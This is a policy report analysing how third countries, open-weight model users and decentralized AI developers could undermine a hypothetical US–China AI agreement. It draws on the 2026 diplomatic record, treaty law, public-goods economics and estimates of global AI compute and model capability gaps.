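# Third countries, non-state actors and decentralized AI developers outside a US–China deal

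## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and whom does it leave out?

The United States and China have the world's two strongest artificial intelligence industries, and in 2026 their governments began official talks about the technology's dangers. By early December 2026, both governments had put two results in writing: a recurring dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither has announced an agreement to limit how its companies train, release or sell AI models.

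A two-party deal, meaning a US–China agreement that sets such limits, remains hypothetical. It would cover most of the leading AI companies. It would not by itself cover a developer in France, Abu Dhabi or Russia, a hobbyist who alters a published model, or volunteers who train a new one over the internet. These are outsiders, meaning states, companies, groups or people that have not accepted the deal. A third country is any state other than the United States and China.

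### How models spread

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is in practice a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to it. Others release "open-weight" models, publishing the file so that anyone can download, run and change it. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China, give the examples of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 from China and gpt-oss and Gemma 4 from the United States. A company can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Officials often call open-weight models "open-source", though strictly that term also implies publishing the code and data behind the model.

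Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, this would take more than four centuries on one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, or about 17 days on 10,000 of them.

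Most developers avoid that cost by starting from a base model, a general model someone else has already trained, and adapting it to their own purpose.

Developers usually adapt a downloaded model by fine-tuning it, which means training it briefly on a small amount of additional data. Fine-tuning can teach a model the vocabulary of Korean contract law, but it can also remove the refusals that the original developer built in. In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe keeping such safeguards in place after download as an unsolved technical problem.

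Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so it can transfer some of a closed model's ability to an open one. US officials have complained more and more forcefully that Chinese companies do this to American models.

### The record from May to November 2026

American and Chinese officials had met to discuss AI before the 2026 talks, in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted to trade. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping each affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

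President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May 2026. On May 14, during the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the two "A.I. superpowers" were going to start talking and would set up a protocol on best practices, to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models" (CNBC, 2026, unofficial transcript). He was describing a plan, not a finished agreement, but no official came closer that month to naming the outsiders as a shared concern.

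The written record from May contains less detail. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment, and does not mention AI. But according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026), the presidents had "constructive exchanges on AI" and agreed to launch talks between the governments. Guo's answer did not mention non-state actors, so Bessent is the only source for that aim. Trump, asked on the flight home which guardrails had come up, answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*.

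The first dialogue took place in September. Two people briefed on the plans had told Reuters that these would be the countries' first official talks devoted only to AI in Trump's second term (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). China's commerce ministry confirmed on September 24 that the talks had taken place, after Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents involving national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this proposal with Trump's post the same day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Trump added that China took the same position, but Xi, standing beside him hours later, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

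Two days later, with Xi's state visit to Washington over, both governments had published lists of results, and their texts matched for the first time. Item seven of Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) records an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses almost the same wording. The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's list has no such item and keeps the term AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell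 the other.

The presidents met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" but did not say what they were. The only specific claim came from Bessent the next day, in another CNBC interview. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said both that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first statement would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

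Both versions of the understanding come from Bessent's account of the meeting. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Four kinds of deal

"A US–China deal on AI" can mean very different promises. It helps to sort them by what each government would have to stop doing.

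| Kind of deal | What each side promises | Nearest thing on the record, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange of warnings | To tell the other about dangerous incidents or discoveries | The incident channel, in both governments' September lists |
| Limits on use | Not to put AI to certain purposes | The 2024 statements on nuclear weapons; Bessent's account of Shenzhen |
| Limits on release | Not to let certain models out, or only under conditions | Bessent's May remark about non-state actors |
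| Limits on training | Not to build models above some size or capability | Nothing |

An exchange of warnings is the least demanding kind of agreement. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, proposes a voluntary channel for technical information, with no enforceable commitments. Its suggested topics include misuse by non-state actors, theft by third parties and loss of control over a system. The channel works even if no outsider joins, because the two governments would use it partly to warn each other about outsiders.

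Experts disagree about whether the talks should aim higher. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly, which would mean limits on training or something close to them. The analyst Paul Triolo expects no arms control but thinks the governments could define red lines, including for model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both ideas too ambitious. They want technical experts to exchange testing methods and safeguards, with neither side making its own restraint conditional on the other's. Their model is the 2024 nuclear statements, in which each government had its own reasons to keep humans in charge and the two had to negotiate only when and where to say so. That reasoning suits a limit on use that both sides already favor, but it applies poorly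 to a limit on training, because each side would fear that the other might keep going.

People also disagree about limits on releasing open-weight models. Loke and Casper regard these models as a promising place to begin cooperation, because researchers anywhere can download one and check it against a standard without trusting the developer or the other government. They propose a joint technical working group, then perhaps shared standards for high-risk open models. MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome joint work on making open models safer but warn against pressing China to restrict them. Almost all of China's models are open, and Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry.

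A deal limiting the release of open-weight models would also have Washington seeking a restriction that it does not ask its own companies to accept. A June 2026 executive order called for voluntary government testing of models before release, but the resulting framework of August 2026 exempts open-weight models. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so these details come from Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Companies may submit closed models for review, and the framework explicitly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release. This is consistent with the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which praised open models for their "geostrategic value". Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. For now, both governments would have to change policy before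 such a deal could affect anyone else.

### Whom a treaty binds

Even if the two governments signed a treaty with real limits, it would create no obligations for a third state without that state's consent. This rule is in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the rules for treaties. Article 35 adds that the third state must accept an obligation expressly and in writing. China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice. Custom is also the only way around the consent rule, and Article 38 preserves it. If enough states come to follow a treaty's rule as law, the rule can bind countries that never joined the treaty, though that usually takes years.

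The 2026 results fall well short of this. The Convention applies to written agreements governed by international law. Two parallel press documents probably do not qualify, and an understanding that one cabinet member described on television certainly does not.

A treaty of this sort would bind companies and individuals only indirectly. It would put duties on states, and each state would have to impose them on the developers within its jurisdiction, which mostly follows territory and nationality. A government that has jurisdiction can act fast. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that on June 12, 2026, the US government sent the AI company Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to its two most capable models, and Anthropic withdrew the one it had released to the public three days earlier. The same order would not have had the same effect on a company in Paris, although US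 controls on chip exports give Washington some indirect influence abroad.

Jurisdiction is even harder to apply to published models. China bans Hugging Face, the largest Western site for sharing open models, yet Loke and Casper report that Chinese companies made 41% of the models people download from it. A single download can involve a Chinese developer, a Western platform and a user in a third country, and a US–China deal would cover only some of them.

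The outsiders fall into four broad classes:

- Third countries with AI developers of their own, among them the members of the European Union, the Gulf monarchies, India, South Korea and Japan. Their governments could accept the limits, bargain over them or refuse, and their developers would be free to continue until they accepted. Several have joined wider initiatives, such as the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but membership does not commit them to anything Washington and Beijing might agree.
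- Russia and other states under sanctions. They too could consent, but the United States already denies them much of what it might otherwise threaten to withhold.
- Individuals and small groups that work with models already published, or with stolen ones. Many live in the United States or China and so fall under the law of a party to the deal. The authorities would still have to find them.
- Groups that train a model together on computers in many places, linked by the ordinary internet. The participants may sit under a dozen legal systems, and there may be no company at the center to receive an order.

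## Why can a few outsiders undo an agreement between the two leaders?

How much damage outsiders can do depends on what the deal is meant to produce. A limit on releasing dangerous AI models is more like an agreement to keep a secret than an agreement to build a telescope. Two countries building a telescope lose nothing when a third stays out, but they can't keep a secret unless everyone else who knows it keeps quiet too.

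Economists treat problems like this as public goods problems. A public good is available to everyone, and one person's use leaves no less of it for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples, and suggest that AI safety may be another. The usual difficulty is free-riding, in which a country is tempted to let others provide the good because it benefits whether or not it contributes.

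### Weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that free-riding depends on how contributions combine. In the textbook case they add up, as with carbon dioxide, where cutting a tonne of emissions helps by the same amount whichever country does it. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. A sea wall around an island works this way, since water comes in at the lowest section however high the rest is. For a best-shot good, the largest contribution determines what everyone gets. Once one laboratory has found a vaccine and published the recipe, the work of the laboratories that failed adds nothing.

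Preventing the release of a model is a weakest-link good, meaning that one developer can undo the restraint of all the others. Suppose ten developers can each build a model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon. If nine keep the weights private and one publishes them, anyone can get the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, each developer relies solely on its own judgment in deciding whether to publish, without shared standards.

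The public can download a model as capable as the best one anyone has published, so a single developer can break a limit on published models. How many developers could do this depends on where the limit is set. Few could publish a model at today's frontier, but many more could match the frontier of a year or two ago.

When an outsider breaks a limit on releasing a model, everyone can get the model, but people with few alternatives gain the most. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models actors who respond to a developer withholding its model by trying to build a substitute, steal one or buy access through a middleman. If an actor finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), and a release is worth that fraction of the model's full usefulness to it. Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies.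 After one year, they would have a 61% chance of already holding a substitute, so a release would add only 39% of the model's usefulness. An opportunist with no other way to get a substitute would gain nearly all of it.

In theory, people should free-ride less on weakest-link goods than on other public goods. An islander who neglects one section of the wall floods along with everyone else, and no neighbor can make up the difference. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play public-goods games for money and found, as the theory predicts, the least free-riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games.

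That result is less encouraging when the players want different things. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) shows that identical players don't need a treaty to provide a weakest-link good. Unequal players need one, and it fails unless some of them compensate others. AI developers are very unequal. A company with a leading closed model earns money by keeping its weights private, while a company that is behind may win users and influence by publishing its own. Even a well-designed institution may not be enough. In the experiments in *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025), players could form an institution that should have guaranteed the best outcome, but they still fell short of it.

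### The chance that somebody publishes

Suppose each of N developers has a probability p of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten developers each pose an independent 5% risk, their combined risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If a deal eliminates the risk from two of them, the other eight still pose a combined risk of 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, a reduction of about six percentage points. The deal would have to cover eight of the ten to bring the risk below 10%.

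The two leaders may be much likelier to publish than anyone else. If each leader has a 50% chance of publishing and each of the other eight has a 5% chance, the risk without a deal is 83%. Binding the leaders again cuts it to 34%, because the remaining risk comes only from the outsiders. The leaders' restraint makes a difference only if no outsider publishes, so the size of the cut is the chance that at least one leader would have published (75%) multiplied by the chance that no outsider does (66%).

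It is hard to say which case is closer to reality. Almost all of China's models are open-weight, which suggests the unequal case, but a Chinese company might still hesitate to release a model it knew to be dangerous. The calculation also assumes that both leaders comply perfectly. If theft or cheating left each leader with a 5% chance instead of zero, the risk would be 40%. The risk grows over time, too. If each of eight outsiders has a 5% chance of publishing each year, the chance that at least one publishes within five years is 87%, so over that period a two-party deal mostly postpones a release.

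Developers read the same research and react to the same news, so their decisions tend to move together rather than independently. In the extreme case, where all ten publish or none does, the risk is only 5%. But binding two of them would then achieve nothing, because the other eight would still publish in the same cases.

The deal itself may also change what outsiders do. Many of them start from the leaders' published models or train on the leaders' outputs, and without those they might have nothing dangerous to publish. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that advances through its own research and by absorbing a fraction of the gap each month. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. That figure is not a measurement but a result of assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months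 to catch a leader that stopped. The follower in the model is also a rival power, not a third country. Still, if a deal halved each outsider's chance of publishing to 2.5%, the remaining risk would be 18% instead of 34%. A deal could also make outsiders more likely to publish, since one that publishes while the leaders do not has the market to itself. If each outsider's chance rose to 10%, the risk would be 57%.

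### The most optimistic developer decides

A careful, well-meaning developer can still publish something harmful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want the best for the world and act only if the action seems beneficial. Each member estimates the action's value with some random error, too high as often as too low. If any one member can act alone, whether the action happens depends on the highest estimate rather than the average, and the larger the group, the further the highest estimate tends to lie above the true value. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

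In the paper's main example, the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and members' errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action to be good. The chance that at least one member acts is about 50% with four members and 82% with ten. Binding two of the ten not to act lowers it only to 75%.

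A US–China deal might also remove the best judges from the group, because the leading companies probably test their models more thoroughly than smaller developers can. If the outsiders' errors were twice as large, each would have a 31% chance of misjudging the release, and there would be a 95% chance that at least one of eight would publish.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy was fueling the Cold War by shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues don't say that the magazine was wrong, but the four governments could no longer keep the secret by agreeing among themselves once an outsider who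 disagreed could work it out.

The proposed remedy is for each member to become more cautious as the group grows, or to defer to a vote or an institution. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar, California, could agree on guidelines the following February. Deferring to national law doesn't solve an international problem, though, because the country with the most favorable view of the action is the most likely to permit it. A US–China deal would bind only two countries, and any other could still permit the action. The two powers could still reduce the danger by sharing what they know about a model's risks, since better evidence would reduce outsiders' errors even if none of them signed an agreement.

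The model is too generous to real developers, who also have commercial reasons to publish. A more basic objection is that dissenters are often right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further. If publishing a model would do more good than harm, it is fortunate that one developer is enough, and a deal to stop publication would be a mistake. This argument is strong against a general ban on open-weight models, but weaker against a limit that applies only to models that have shown a specific, serious danger in testing.

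### When two are enough

Even if two signatories can't prevent a release, starting with everyone would make an agreement harder to reach. The curse also works in reverse, because when a plan needs unanimous consent, the most pessimistic party can block it. If ten governments must all ratify a treaty and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the treaty fails about 40% of the time. With two governments, it fails about 10% of the time.

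Small agreements can also be worth having when others stay out. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied situations in which each player does better by ignoring a restriction, whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if all of them observed it. Schelling used k for the smallest number of players who gain by cooperating even if nobody else joins. A group of that size may resent the free riders but is still better off than with no agreement.

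*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) applies the idea to treaties, which must be self-enforcing because no world government can compel a country to join or stay. In the simplest version of the model, each contribution costs the contributor c and gives every player b, contributor or not. Since b is less than c, nobody contributes alone. When k players contribute, each receives kb − c, so the group gains if k is greater than c/b. For a group of two, this means 2b must exceed c.

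In Barrett's five-country example, each contribution takes c = 4 from the contributor and gives b = 3 to every country, including the contributor. A country that contributes alone loses 1. If two contribute, they gain 2 each, while the three free riders gain 6 each. All five would gain 11 each if they all contributed, but the agreement stays at two members. A third country's gain would fall from 6 to 5 if it joined, and a signatory's would fall from 2 to 0 if it left, because the other signatory would no longer have a reason to contribute. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) calls these the no-entry and no-exit conditions, and attributes the small size of such coalitions to free-riding.

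In the model, when the benefit of each contribution is large compared with its cost, fewer countries are needed to make an agreement worthwhile. The agreement therefore stays small just when universal cooperation would be most valuable. Barrett (1994) had similarly found that self-enforcing environmental treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

Whether the United States and China meet the condition depends on how much of the benefit remains after outsiders act. Schelling contrasts a lighthouse with whaling. A lighthouse needs only enough shipowners to cover its cost, and if a few can do so, it is worth building no matter how many others use it for free. Whaling limits depend instead on how many whalers stay outside the agreement, because if enough boats hunt without limit, no group gains by restraining itself.

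Some AI deals would benefit the two powers whatever outside developers publish, such as a deal to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons or to warn each other about accidents. A limit on training would make each power safer by stopping the riskiest work in both countries, but only until somebody else reaches the same point. In Gan's worked example, a pause that both sides keep is worth 2.5 to each, compared with 1 if there is no agreement, and monitoring reduces the 2.5 to about 1.6 at the start. Gan's model has no outsiders. If they reduced the value of the pause by about another 0.6, it would be worth no more than having no agreement, and neither power would have a reason to agree to it.

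A limit on release is much more like whaling. In the unequal case from before, there are two leaders at 50% each and eight outsiders. Let H be the harm each leader would suffer if anyone published the model, and c what each would lose by holding back, such as sales and influence. With the outsiders at 5% each, joint restraint lowers the risk of publication by 50 percentage points, so both leaders gain if H is more than about twice c. If one leader is already holding back, the other's restraint lowers the risk by 33 points, so that leader gains if H is more than three times c. A leader acting alone lowers the risk by only 17 points.

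| Each outsider's chance of publishing | Both leaders gain from a deal if H exceeds | Each keeps its promise unforced if H exceeds | Each would hold back alone if H exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.3c | 2c | 4c |
| 5% | 2.0c | 3.0c | 6.0c |
| 20% | 7.9c | 11.9c | 23.8c |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show several situations that call for different deals. With outsiders at 5% and H between two and three times c, both leaders want the deal but each is tempted to cheat, so they need monitoring and some penalty. Between three and six times c, each will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, so reliable information may be enough. Above six times c, neither needs a deal. Powers in this position gain from providing a public good whatever others contribute, and Blomquist and colleagues call them a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson.

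When the outsiders' chance rises from 5% to 20%, every threshold roughly quadruples. A deal that made sense when H was five times c no longer does, even though nothing has changed between Washington and Beijing. Outsiders can also raise c, because the leaders lose more by holding back if customers, researchers and investment move to countries without limits. Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, faced the same problem because factories could move to countries that hadn't signed.

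Barrett's model shows why the two powers would often fail if they tried to bring outsiders in by threatening to abandon the deal. In the five-country example, the two signatories are better off with their agreement than without it, so nobody would believe the threat. Outsiders would need another reason to join. The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason by restricting trade with non-members, and in Caparrós and Finus's model, payments can also persuade reluctant countries to join.

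## How much AI capability lies outside the United States and China?

The damage that outsiders could do to a US–China deal depends on how many of them can build a powerful model without American or Chinese help. Assessments of their capability differ depending on whether they measure chips, training runs or test scores. Third countries hold a little under a fifth of the world's AI computing power, but they account for almost none of the computing used to train the largest models. On a broad test in April 2026, the best Chinese models were about three months behind the most capable models at the time, and a French model was more than a year behind.

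### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, published an estimate in October 2026 of where the world's AI chips have gone. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, explains that customs records show where most of the supply goes because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the finished silicon to its memory and connections. Epoch adds an estimate of the chips China makes for itself.

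The American share is growing. 何 reports that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, leaving 22% for the rest of the world, including China, compared with 28% over the whole period.

These are shares of computing power, not of chips. Epoch usually adds up different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the compute, because many of its chips are slow ones that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of one such chip, the H20, and that together they equal only 224,000 H100s. The unit is better suited to training than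 to running a finished model, because it doesn't count memory speed. The H20 has unusually fast memory and may be better than an H100 for serving users.

An 18% share is also a large amount in absolute terms. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes Epoch's July list of more than 60 giant AI data centers, running or under construction, three of them in China. The listed centers have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of around 44 million, of which 18% is about 8 million. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If it grew at the same rate the year before, then less than two years ago the whole world had only about 8 million H100-equivalents. So if a deal set its limit at the frontier of late 2024, third countries would already have about as much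 computing power as the whole world had then.

It is harder to say how the 18% divides among third countries. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's research note that draws on Epoch's data, gives the United States 75%, China 15%, the European Union just under 5% and all other countries 5%. That puts the third-country share at only about 10%. The note may use older data, since its American and Chinese shares match a May 2025 count of GPU clusters in which Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France played marginal roles. A count of clusters could also miss smaller installations that appear in customs records.

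A European estimate is roughly consistent with the bank's figure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, based on a database of known and announced sites, projects that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centers by the end of 2026, most of them in the Nordic countries. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and a data center needs roughly twice the power of its chips, so 2 gigawatts could run about 1.4 million H100s. That would be 3% of the world total, or somewhat more with newer chips, which do more work per watt. The forecast projects that Europe will grow to almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with 37% of that in France. It also projects that the remaining third countries combined will overtake Europe and reach around 11% of world compute.

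### Who owns them and who uses them

Many of the chips in third countries belong to American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share is close to the 72% located in the United States only by coincidence. If Microsoft builds a data center in Norway, its chips count toward Norway's share by location and America's share by ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the largest US cloud companies commonly build abroad, but does not estimate how much of their compute is there.

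The ownership figures set a rough ceiling on third countries' share. Owners outside the top five companies hold 29%. Chinese companies account for perhaps 10 points of that, which leaves at most 19 for third countries. Some of that remainder belongs to other American owners, such as SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave, so third-country companies probably own well under 18%.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find the same split between territory and ownership across the whole industry, from raw materials to finished services. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one located in Switzerland. Vietnam shows the reverse, with four positions in the country but only one held by Vietnamese companies. Liu and Turobov warn that neither location nor ownership proves that a government controls the activity.

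A chip's user may be in a different country from both its owner and the data center that houses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch attributes that compute to the cloud companies. Chinese developers also rent compute abroad. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) describes a Singaporean company, Megaspeed, that bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers, put them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that chips rented this way and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Chinese companies therefore use part of the compute located in third countries, and China's true share is probably above 10%.

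### Who trains large models

A country can host many chips without anyone there using them to train a large model. One way to check is to count models. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and assigns each to the countries where its developers' institutions are based.

That threshold was demanding in 2020 but is low now. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 60 times as much compute. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about three days. This would cost at least a few hundred thousand dollars, which a university consortium could afford.

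Counting models above such a low threshold makes third countries look stronger than they are. Sixty models that each just cross it together use no more compute than that single 100-billion-parameter model, yet they count sixty times as much. Joint projects inflate the totals further, because a model with authors in Paris and New York counts once for France and once for the United States. Some developers are also hard to assign to one country. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London, but its owner is based in California.

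Total training compute is a better measure of who can work at the largest scale. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds it up for each year using Epoch's database of notable models, and splits each multinational model's compute equally among its countries so that it counts only once. In the data up to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total, so third countries' share of frontier training compute is far below their 18% share of chips.

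Poleg's totals include only models whose training compute Epoch has estimated, and developers often don't disclose that figure. But the largest developers that withhold it are American, so better data would probably make the third-country share even smaller.

Ownership explains part of the gap between the two shares, since American companies can use their foreign data centers for their own models or rent them to customers anywhere. Many chips are also used to answer users' requests rather than to train models. The rest of the gap exists because the chips are dispersed. A developer with even a few percent of the eight million H100-equivalents in one place would have ample compute for a frontier model, but those in third countries are divided among dozens of states and many owners, few of whom want to risk billions of dollars on a single model.

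### How far behind the models are

Test scores measure the finished models instead of what went into them. The company Artificial Analysis tests models in areas such as coding, physics and general knowledge, and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index.

Gaps on the index are easier to interpret as lags, where a lag is the time between the frontier reaching a score and a given developer reaching it. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that on April 30, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 60 and the best Chinese models scored 54. The best score a year earlier was 35, so the frontier had risen 25 points in 12 months. At that rate, the 6-point gap is a lag of 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 years, or about three months.

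| Model | Developer | Score, April 2026 | Approximate lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, United States | 60 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, United States | 57 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI, China | 54 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 52 | 4 months |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral, France | 27 | 16 months |

Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* (2026) gives the French score and dates it to April 10, apparently on the same version of the index. The 16-month figure is an extrapolation that assumes the frontier moved at the same speed before April 2025 as after. "More than a year" is safer, since the frontier was already at 35 a year earlier. That puts this model outside the group this report calls frontier-adjacent, which is roughly a year or less behind on broad tests.

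Mistral Small 4 is a small model and may not have been the best from a third country. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists its larger successor, Mistral Large 4, at 26, but apparently on a newer and harder version of the index, so that figure doesn't show whether third countries had a better model. The April ranking of open-weight models also put third countries behind the United States and China. The top ten models were all Chinese, and the two best from anywhere else, Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, were American, so no third-country open-weight model can have ranked higher than thirteenth.

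The standard set by Chinese developers rose again on July 16, 2026, when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that scored 57 and ranked third in the world. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and the top three models, led by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, within three points of each other.

Those scores do not belong in the table above because the scale evidently changed. At least six developers had a model above 50 in April, but only two did by early June. K3's lag can instead be estimated from the model it matched. Artificial Analysis (2026) judged K3 comparable to GPT-5.5, which had been available since at least the end of April. Moonshot therefore took around two and a half to three months to match it, in line with the earlier estimate.

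K3 did even better on some practical work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model ranked second on a private test of office tasks with thousands of input files, with a rating of 1543 to Fable 5's 1574. But it cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

A developer that is three months behind on a broad index can be further behind in the abilities that matter most for a deal. In April, the three best Chinese models scored between 4% and 12% on a test of research-level physics, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3 came out ten weeks later and may have shortened that lag, but a good score on office work is weak evidence of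 hacking ability.

China's position also shows that a country's share of chips is a poor guide to how good its best model is. China has about 10% of the world's compute on its territory, and its companies rent more elsewhere, yet it stays only a few months behind the frontier. Third countries together have more chips than that, but the French model was still over a year behind. Third countries might therefore close much of the gap without a larger share of the world's chips, if a few developers could use a good part of the chips already there.

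### What the measures miss

Developers can use a model internally for months before anyone outside tests it. Counting these unreleased models would probably raise American companies' standing the most, because they have the most compute to use on models they don't sell. The true lags behind them are therefore likely to be longer than those measured from public models. The counts here would also miss a secret government project in a third country, although its chips might appear in customs data.

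These measures can also miss specialized models. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins or guides a drone can need far less than 10²³ FLOP, and a broad index of coding and general knowledge would be a poor measure of how good it is. A third country could be at the frontier in one dangerous field while more than a year behind on everything in the table.

The largest omission is what outsiders gain by downloading models. When Moonshot launched K3, it said it would publish the weights on July 27, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). For anyone who can run such a model, the lag is a few months plus the wait for the weights, rather than more than a year.

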